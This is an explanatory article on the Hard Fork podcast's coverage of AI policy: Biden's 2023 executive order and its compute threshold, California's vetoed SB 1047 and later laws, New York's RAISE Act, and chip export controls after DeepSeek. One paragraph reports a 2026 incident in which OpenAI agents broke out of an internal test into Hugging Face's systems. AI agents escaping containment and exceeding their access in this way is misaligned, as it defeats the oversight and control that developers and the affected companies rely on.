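# How the Hard Fork podcast covered AI policy: SB 1047, chip export controls and executive orders

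## The show, its hosts and Biden's 2023 executive order

Hard Fork was a weekly technology podcast that The New York Times published from autumn 2022 to September 2026. Its hosts were Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, the founder and editor of Platformer, an independent newsletter about technology and democracy. The show ran during most of the first American attempts to govern generative AI. President Biden signed an executive order on the technology in October 2023. In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Policymakers in Washington argued over which advanced chips American firms could sell to China, and President Trump later replaced Biden's order with his own.

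Roose and Newton pitched the show in 2021, when Silicon Valley was enthusiastic about cryptocurrency. They expected to cover the effort to rebuild the internet on the blockchain rather than AI, as Newton recalled in his farewell column, *What was Hard Fork?* (2026). By the launch, crypto was in decline, and one of the first episodes dealt with the collapse of the exchange FTX. A few weeks into the run, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2023, Roose published his long conversation with an erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which drew worldwide attention and a fair amount of ridicule. After that, by Newton's account, the show covered AI more intensively than any other story, and its audience grew as the hosts talked about it more.

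Episodes usually ran for about an hour and combined the week's news with an interview and a lighter segment, such as HatGPT, a quick run through tech headlines. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were regular guests, as were researchers, teachers, students and doctors. Newton wrote that he and Roose had asked the executives from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. Because the hosts already took language models very seriously, they were likely to think a rule about future models worth their time, while more sceptical hosts might have dismissed it. They were also unusually close to the companies that such rules would bind.

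Newton published his farewell on 17 September 2026, the day before the final episode. By then he and Roose had formed their own company and announced a successor, Machine Gods, in partnership with the public broadcaster NPR. It started in October, comes out twice a week and is due to move to public radio stations early in 2027. The hosts call their approach "AI realism", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), a report by the site Newsroom America. They place themselves between sceptics who think language models will never approach superintelligence and accelerationists who want the government to spread the technology as fast as possible. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective have funded the venture, and the hosts say funders will not influence editorial decisions.

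### The hosts' disclosures

The show has two potential conflicts of interest when it covers AI policy. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training models on its work, and has since sued the AI search company Perplexity. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals.

According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton's boyfriend started at Anthropic as a software engineer in January 2025, and the couple got engaged in February 2026. His partner found the job independently of Newton, and Anthropic did not know of the relationship when he applied. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. Newton writes that his partner will not give him confidential information or act as a source, and that his partner's work lies outside Newton's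 focus on product and policy.

Newton was disclosing the relationship on air by 31 January 2025. In Hard Fork's *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!* (2025), about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, his line "I'm in love with a man who works at Anthropic" followed the notice about the Times lawsuit. The words "as always" introduced both disclosures, so he may have mentioned the relationship earlier that month. But four days before, the hosts recorded an emergency episode on the same company, Hard Fork's *Your Guide to the DeepSeek Freakout* (2025), and made neither disclosure in their conversation. A year later, in Hard Fork's *Is A.I. Eating the Labor Market?* (2026), Newton changed "boyfriend" to "fiancé" and said he had been making the disclosure "for the past year or so", which fits a start in January 2025.

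If these interests bias the coverage at all, both would bias it against OpenAI. The tie to Anthropic is more awkward for policy coverage, since Anthropic builds the kind of model that most proposed rules would regulate and takes public positions on those rules. Neither interest applied yet when the show discussed Biden's order. The Times filed its suit in December 2023, some weeks after the episode, and Newton's partner joined Anthropic more than a year after it.

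### How Executive Order 14110 worked

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It ran to more than 100 pages, mostly instructions for agencies to study something, write guidance or set standards. The most important part for AI companies was a requirement to report to the government, which applied only to developers of very large models.

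The order identified those models with a compute threshold: a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, again and again against an enormous body of text, and each adjustment takes additions and multiplications. For language models a common rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

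where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, which comes to roughly 1.02 × 10^26. That is just over the line, which Biden's order drew at 10^26. (It set a lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and told the Commerce Department to keep the definitions up to date.)

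Regulators like this kind of trigger because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree first on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. SB 1047 later used a similar one. But the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to danger.

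When Biden signed the order in 2023, its central requirement didn't cover any model that people could already use. Newton pointed out in his Platformer column on the signing, *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the amount of computation used to train any frontier model at the time, including GPT-4. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability when it is released.) He and Roose both expected the next generation of models from OpenAI, Google and others to cross the threshold.

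In *With Executive Order, White House Tries to Balance A.I.'s Potential and Peril*, Roose (2023) explained that companies above the threshold had to notify the government and share their safety test results before releasing a model to the public. The order did not set a score that a model had to reach or give any official the power to stop a release because of poor results.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to give the order legal force. The 1950 law lets the president compel American companies to support efforts important to national security. Fifteen large technology companies had already made voluntary promises about AI safety over the preceding months, but Roose thought the act could make the new rules enforceable. Newton said that while the order stood, a company that ignored its new duties could face legal trouble.

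The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to devise standard tests of how well and how safely models perform. Firms that rent out computing power, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, would have to tell the government about their foreign customers. Agencies had to assess the risk that AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and keep algorithms from worsening discrimination in housing, federal benefits and criminal justice. Other provisions aimed to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas.

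The order was milder on deepfakes than some headlines suggested. It directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on watermarking, which embeds a signal in content to show that a machine made it, and on other ways to establish that content is authentic. Such guidance can set a norm for government and willing companies, but it does not require private developers to watermark anything, and people who want to deceive have good reason to choose a tool without watermarking.

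A president can direct agencies only within powers that Congress has already granted, and Congress had passed no general law on AI. It would have had to pass one to create a licensing system run by a new regulator, or to set new rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. Newton also warned his readers that week that the next president could simply reverse the order, as Trump did in January 2025.

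### "Casey Goes to the White House"

Newton was in the East Room when Biden signed the order, and his visit opened the show that Friday, 3 November 2023. According to the New York Times' description of the episode, *Casey Goes to the White House* (2023), that segment was followed by an interview with Rebecca Tushnet, an expert on copyright law, about a lawsuit against the makers of AI image generators, and then a round of HatGPT. The description also directs listeners to the column each host had written that week. This account of Newton's and Roose's views on the order draws on those two columns and the description.

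Vice President Kamala Harris spoke first at the ceremony and called the safe adoption of AI a "moral, ethical, and societal duty", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023). Newton particularly remembered Biden leaving his script to talk about deepfakes of himself. "When the hell did I say that?" the president recalled thinking, and the audience laughed. Biden warned, as scripted, that a three-second recording of someone's voice was enough to fool that person's family, then added that it could fool the person too. Some of the laughter sounded nervous to Newton, as if it came from people who expected to be faked themselves.

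Newton also interviewed Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, who was on leave from Georgetown University, where he taught about cybersecurity and AI. Buchanan talked about AI's benefits. His main example was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and that researchers now use to look for drugs. He hoped for similar gains in local weather forecasting, renewable energy and reducing waste on the electricity grid. These hopes help explain why the order, despite its reputation for caution, also promoted AI for cyber defence, cheaper medicines and tutoring. Newton quoted nothing from Buchanan on how the administration would enforce the reporting duty.

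Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was more revealing, because Newton asked her about the dispute over open-weight models, which the order had avoided. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of these models, which both columns call "open-source". Her answer suggested that the administration had not decided what it thought. She told Platformer that if she were still in venture capital she would say the technology was democratizing, and if she were still at the Defense Department she would say it was proliferating.

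Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division, said that week that large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, accused OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning they wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, replied that governments should act before the dangers were imminent.

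Newton came home with two conclusions. The first was that the government was regulating AI at the right time, having learned from almost entirely ignoring social media. He gave the industry some of the credit, naming Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as executives who had pushed early and loudly for rules. He wrote this more than a year before he had the connection, through his fiancé's employer, that listeners cite to explain his later sympathy for regulation.

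He also concluded that the AI industry was getting regulation "largely on its own terms", which he saw as both good and bad. He wrote that the order created paperwork but no real hurdles, and that companies could go on building much as before. He expected the European Union's AI Act to leave the United States once again as the most permissive market for developers.

Roose's reporting supports this. Several executives he spoke to on the day of the signing seemed relieved that they would not need a licence to train large models, an idea some in the industry had called draconian. The order also did not require them to withdraw any products, and it did not address their use of copyrighted material in training. Open-source developers could accept the order too, for the time being, because it did not impose the barrier Ng and LeCun had feared. It neither required a licence nor restricted the release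 of open-weight models.

Roose viewed the order more favorably than Newton did. In his account, people worried about extinction got the reporting duty, those worried about bias got the provisions on discrimination, and the companies got their visas and were otherwise mostly left alone. He judged that it struck "a careful balance between pragmatism and caution" and that, with Congress doing nothing, these were probably the clearest guardrails the country would get for the foreseeable future. He ended by asking whether AI would advance too fast for the White House, as it had for the EU, which first published its AI Act in 2021, just before generative AI arrived and made much of the draft obsolete. He did not apply that question to the 10^26 threshold, though a fixed number is an obvious candidate to become obsolete too.

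R Street, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, thought the order went much too far. In *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published on the day of the signing, it objected to the White House acting unilaterally and pointed to "sprawling directives to over a dozen agencies". Both R Street and Roose thought Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive law soon. Roose was glad of the order for that reason, while R Street thought the executive was doing a job that belonged to the legislature. The objection has force as a point about who should make the rules, but "cage" is harder to defend as a description of what developers faced in 2023, when their main duty was to report on models they had not yet built.

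Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, academic researchers whom Newton quoted at some length, made the opposite complaint in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They found a "glaring absence of transparency requirements" and listed what developers could still keep private, including their training data, the labour that went into annotating it, how they evaluated their models, and how people used them and with what effects. Newton agreed that the order did almost nothing about transparency. Roose had also said that companies were relieved partly because they could keep the size of their models and their training methods private. This is the stronger of the two objections, because the safety results went to the government and nothing in the order entitled outside researchers to see them.

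## California: the SB 1047 veto and the laws that followed

Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, but they could release a model regardless of the results. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed at the end of August 2024, would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Many leading developers are based in California, so the bill would have been almost a national rule.

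### What the bill would have required

As the California Legislature sent it to the governor, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The operations threshold matched the one in Biden's order. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data), but only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

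Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full version on request.

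The tests were for "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

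Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care before release than about its shutdown clause. A company that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines, and the bill did not require this, because a "full shutdown" covered only training and the copies that the developer controlled. But the duty of care extended to "derivatives", including copies from which someone else had stripped the safeguards, so a company would have had to consider what strangers might do with its model before publishing it.

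From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that just met the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an injunction.

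### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law promises the large companies had already made, the security association ASIS reported in *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Elon Musk backed the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning. Anthropic came close to backing it. After amendments, the company thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but still found parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

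Meta, Google, OpenAI and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California" (quoted by the law firm Linklaters). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that it would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The bill would have applied to World Labs only if it spent more than two-fifths of that on computing to train a single model from scratch, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Any harm to small firms would mostly have been indirect, for instance if large companies stopped publishing the open-weight models that small ones build on.

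Some of the argument was about liability. Nathan Calvin, who had helped to shape the bill, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the companies seemed to believe nobody could sue them over software, but that the common law has no exception for harm done by a computer. If he was right, the bill would have changed less than its opponents feared. It would still have let the state act before anyone was hurt, which ordinary lawsuits rarely allow.

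By the autumn, people were using positions on the bill to identify allies and opponents. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on the Lawfare podcast that it had become a "litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where and how people used a system, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

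Wiener replied that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. That was roughly accurate, even though Biden's reporting rule was in force.

### The episode of 4 October 2024

Hard Fork discussed the veto that Friday in an episode called *Can California Regulate A.I.?* According to its published description, the hosts go through 18 other AI bills that Newsom had signed over the previous month, which had attracted much less attention, and explain what they mean for the rest of the country.

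That choice of subject was useful because those bills were the alternative Newsom was offering. They regulated particular uses of AI, and two of them protected performers against deepfakes of their likenesses, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. But rules on use can also fail. A federal judge blocked AB 2839, a law Newsom had signed against deceptive AI content in elections, on free speech grounds the same week. Paul, Weiss' *Revisiting California's AI Regulatory Efforts* discussed AB 2839 and SB 1047 together, as California bills that had run into different problems.

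In its description of the Hard Fork episode, the Times called SB 1047 a bill that "would have curtailed the growth of the technology". That was the opponents' prediction. The bill did not cap the size of models or the computing power a company could use, and developers would not have needed a licence. It also proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to help researchers and start-ups. Wiener, however, understated the bill when he described it as codifying existing promises. A company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, but under the bill it would have risked a lawsuit. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could well have delayed some releases. A fairer summary is that the bill would have required developers of the largest models to take care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue those who didn't.

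### Is size a poor guide to danger?

Newsom's argument about size is open to a test that nobody could run in September 2024. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that competed with the best American ones. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute,

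C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

This is about one-thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047. American developers have since also learned to get more capability from less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

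Newsom was right that the threshold would miss important models, but he had warned about small, specialised ones. The models it missed were general-purpose systems from leading laboratories, whose training methods had improved so much that a frontier model no longer required 10^26 operations.

The bill's supporters had two replies. One was that the state has to act when a company builds a model, because afterwards it is too late. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the alternative was to let companies develop unsafe systems and then tell people what not to do with them, with no way to enforce it. This is a good answer to Newsom's wish for rules based on use, because a rule about high-risk settings can guide a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis but won't stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon. On this view, a compute threshold is a way to identify the developers who ought to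 look for danger, rather than a measure of danger itself, and it spares other developers the paperwork.

Their other reply was that the number could change, since the bill required a state agency to revise the compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. This was only a partial answer. The threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until the first revision, and the law would not have covered most of the models Kaplan described. The agency also had no power to lower the $100 million cost threshold, which would have changed only with inflation. DeepSeek put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's main training run at under $6 million. Because a model had to meet both tests, the law would not have covered DeepSeek-V3 however far the agency lowered the compute threshold.

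The weakness was real, but it was a reason to choose a better trigger rather than to impose no duties on anyone. Newsom himself accepted a similar trigger a year later.

### SB 53, the chatbot law and OpenAI's subpoena

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead, and he made Li, a prominent opponent of the bill, one of its leaders. In July 2025 Wiener expanded his next bill, SB 53, into a transparency bill for the largest developers, drawing on the group's recommendations and its motto of "trust, but verify", according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

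SB 53 requires large developers to publish the safety standards they follow and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's annual audits and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The law still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it replaces SB 1047's test of model cost with a test of developer revenue. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

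Newton and Roose discussed SB 53 on 17 October 2025, in Hard Fork's *California Regulates A.I. Companions + OpenAI Investigates Its Critics* (2025). A machine-made summary of the episode does not distinguish between the hosts, so this paragraph attributes the opinions to both. They thought the law was toothless. In their view, it mostly wrote down what companies were already doing voluntarily and did not address the hosts' main concerns about how companies develop AI. They were more critical of it than Anthropic, which employed Newton's partner and had endorsed the bill.

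The hosts gave more time to SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of self-harm, and must share it with the state's Department of Public Health along with data on how often they refer users to crisis services. The law also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits sexually explicit images for minors. The subject was topical because Sam Altman had just announced that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions, saying it had dealt with the serious mental health problems. The hosts suspected that OpenAI was bringing back a more flattering personality to keep people using the product.

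According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, a New York law with rules on disclosure and self-harm took effect on 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, which has similar rules, took effect two months later.

The hosts preferred AB 1043, another of that year's bills, to most attempts to check ages online. Under the bill, a parent enters a child's age when setting up a phone, and the operating system passes it to app stores, so nobody has to upload a driver's licence.

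Their guest was Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53 and opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI had sent him a subpoena demanding his communications about both. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court over the restructuring and suspected that Musk, or perhaps Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, was secretly funding or directing its critics. Calvin denied this and said the subpoena was meant to intimidate.

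OpenAI could reasonably ask whether its opponent in a lawsuit was paying for a campaign against it, but questions about money would have settled that. It is hard to see why it also needed Calvin's communications about a state bill, and the demand would worry small groups thinking of supporting future bills. Some OpenAI staff were unhappy about it too. This reminded the hosts of an earlier row over the company's non-disparagement agreements, which had discouraged departing employees from criticising it.

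### State law at the end of 2026

An incident in July 2026 supported the hosts' low opinion of SB 53. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Wiener told the local news site Mission Local that the narrower law had been a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason is that SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a covered model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It would probably have applied to the break-in if the model was large enough to be covered.

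On 18 September 2026, the day of Hard Fork's last episode, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules. The rules revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, his office published its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

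New York has its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, a week after Trump issued an order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and large developers must register by that day through a portal the state opened in November. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety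 Registration Portal* (2026).

All three states rely mainly on disclosure. John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. He argues that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of the 10^26 threshold is good evidence for his argument. But disclosure depends on what companies choose to look for and how candidly they describe it. The Hugging Face break-in has made legislators less willing to rely on that.

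Hochul has said that New York could require an AI "kill switch", the best-known feature of SB 1047 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). At the end of October, two state legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, went further with a bill they call RAISE Act 2.0, which would require state-licensed examiners to check companies' safety claims (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, said that the outside researchers who investigated the break-in got limited access and only a few days.

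The new bill also addresses Newsom's complaint about size. It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, so a company could not avoid it by training more efficiently or by keeping its best model unreleased. A cheap model from a small company would still not be covered. A state office could also limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. SB 1047 gave officials no such power, so the Times' phrase about curtailing the growth of the technology would fit the new bill much better.

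## DeepSeek and the argument over chip export controls

DeepSeek-V3, the cheap Chinese model that SB 1047 would not have covered, also raised doubts about US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had used these rules, which forbid certain foreign sales or require a licence for them, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Yet by January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, seemed to have caught up with the leading American laboratories for a few million dollars. Hard Fork covered DeepSeek twice in one week, and both times the hosts discussed whether the controls had failed.

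### How the controls worked

The Commerce Department's first rule applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. It measured arithmetic with a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip met this test if it scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. A chip met the other test if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, and slow connections leave many of them idle.

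The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could design one for China that failed the second. That chip, the H800, had essentially the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, but its connections ran at 400 gigabytes a second. The department dropped the connection test in October 2023, so the rule then covered the H800 too.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has faster memory than the H100. That makes it well suited to inference, or running a trained model to answer users. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token it generates, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Chinese companies could still buy the H20 legally in January 2025.

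The Biden administration wanted to limit China's military use of AI and widen the American lead. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead as it had before. The United States and its allies also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips, because China could otherwise have made its own chips to replace the imports.

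### The emergency episode

Roose and Newton recorded their first DeepSeek episode on Monday 27 January 2025, while technology shares were falling. A machine-made transcript leaves out the speakers' names, but the hosts address each other often enough to show who made most of the remarks.

Roose explained on Hard Fork that DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, and that few people outside China had paid attention to it before it released V3 in late December. V3 was an ordinary language model, but R1, which followed in January, was a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering, like OpenAI's o1. A few days later, DeepSeek released a free app, which reached number one in Apple's App Store. The app showed users the model's reasoning, while OpenAI kept its own model's reasoning hidden. Newton thought this was an advance in product design because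 people could see how the system had interpreted their question.

Nvidia's shares were down about 18 percent when the hosts spoke; Benzinga later reported a fall of 17 percent. Roose said investors were the most alarmed of three groups. They had assumed that a leading model required billions of dollars and the best chips, and if that was wrong, American companies would face more competitors and have to charge less. He knew someone at a large company whose customers were already asking whether they could switch from OpenAI to DeepSeek if it would cut their costs by 80 percent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had posted that cheaper AI would only increase demand. Roose said this could be true, but it was also what Microsoft's chief executive would say on a day like that.

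The second group, people worried about China, feared that a Chinese company might be first to build AI as capable as a human, and that Chinese censorship would come with it. Users had found that R1 refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Newton agreed that this was a concern but warned against using China as a reason to speed up AI dramatically. He said many people who made that argument had investments that would "pay off handsomely" in a long conflict between the United States and China.

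That is a good reason to check such people's arguments, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also applies to both sides of the dispute over chips. Nvidia makes money if it can sell chips to China, and Anthropic, where Newton's partner worked, benefits if its Chinese competitors can't buy them.

The third group was AI safety experts. DeepSeek had released R1 as an open-weight model, and Roose said that if later versions were dangerous, it would be very hard to confine them to one country or one set of companies. Newton added that the American labs at least employed safety researchers, while DeepSeek had said nothing about its approach to safety. Export controls can make it harder to train a powerful model in China, but they don't affect copies of its weights that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

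### What the $5.5 million paid for

Roose told listeners to take DeepSeek's cost figure with a grain of salt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the calculation. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final stage, which made it more useful to people, took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

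(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = 2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The reported chip-hours are plausible. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for the main run's 14.8 trillion tokens. Its cluster of 2,048 chips would have taken about 54 days, which is consistent with the company's statement that it finished in under two months.

The dollar figure is much less informative, because it only estimates what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and the smaller experiments that settled the design. It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster. At $30,000 a chip, for instance, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. The figure also covers only V3, although DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

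Roose said an OpenAI model of similar performance would have cost roughly 100 times as much to train, which was probably too high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that week that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek compared V3 with, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By Amodei's figure, the difference was closer to tenfold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was several months older than V3.

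Newton thought people were overreacting, partly because the cost of training and running models had been falling fast for years. In some cases, he said, the cost of running a model of a given ability had dropped a thousandfold in a couple of years. He also thought DeepSeek had largely copied techniques that American companies had pioneered at great expense. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) supports him on V3's basic design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Google had used that approach in 2020, and the French company Mistral in its Mixtral model about a year before V3 came out.

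### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

Newton argued that it did not. Companies can use most of their training chips to serve customers afterwards, and DeepSeek suddenly had millions of customers. He said it would have loved the restricted chips, both for large training runs and to meet that demand.

This is a sound reply to anyone who thought DeepSeek had made chips unimportant. But every AI company wants more chips, so the argument shows only that the controls hurt DeepSeek, not that they protected the American lead. V3 was a poor test of whether they did, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The model mainly showed what a talented team could do with chips the first rule allowed.

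On 31 January the hosts asked Jordan Schneider about a claim from Elon Musk and others that DeepSeek was secretly using smuggled chips. Schneider runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk and was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He said it was impossible to know whether the claim was true and that this was a question for American intelligence. His argument depended less on smuggling than on the H20 chip, which he called "basically world-class" for running models. He said the difference between what companies could buy in China and in the West was "actually not that big".

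Schneider still wanted to keep the controls. He expected Chinese companies to keep matching American models soon after their release, and thought the longer contest would be over who could put AI to use across a whole economy, which takes enormous numbers of chips. DeepSeek's founder had said that the export controls were what held the company back. Schneider worried that Trump would give up the controls in a trade deal, perhaps swapping the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines for soybean purchases.

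Schneider's argument for export controls was in effect an argument for tightening them. If the H20 was nearly as good as Western chips for serving users, and serving users would decide the contest, then the existing controls left a large gap where he thought they mattered most.

One of the hosts, apparently Roose, had heard from people he trusted that more efficient methods might soon let a very powerful model run on a MacBook, in which case nobody could control the spread of AI by controlling chips. Schneider thought DeepSeek had made this outcome perhaps ten percentage points more likely, but he still considered it improbable. He said Nvidia's stock would have fallen by 95 percent if investors believed it would happen.

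The other doubt was whether a six-month lead would matter much. In an essay that week, Amodei had distinguished between a world where only the United States and its allies have extremely powerful AI and one where China has it too. The host didn't see much difference between getting there six months earlier and getting there together. Schneider largely agreed, and said that how well each society adapted to AI would matter as much as who built it first. Amodei had argued in the essay that a brief lead could become a lasting one because AI systems will help build better AI systems, and much of the case for strict controls depends on whether he is right.

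### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Amodei had argued in the essay that DeepSeek's progress was in line with existing trends. DeepSeek also had tens of thousands of high-end chips from before the rules tightened, according to McKay in *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. Amodei concluded that the controls were working and that the United States needed them more than ever.

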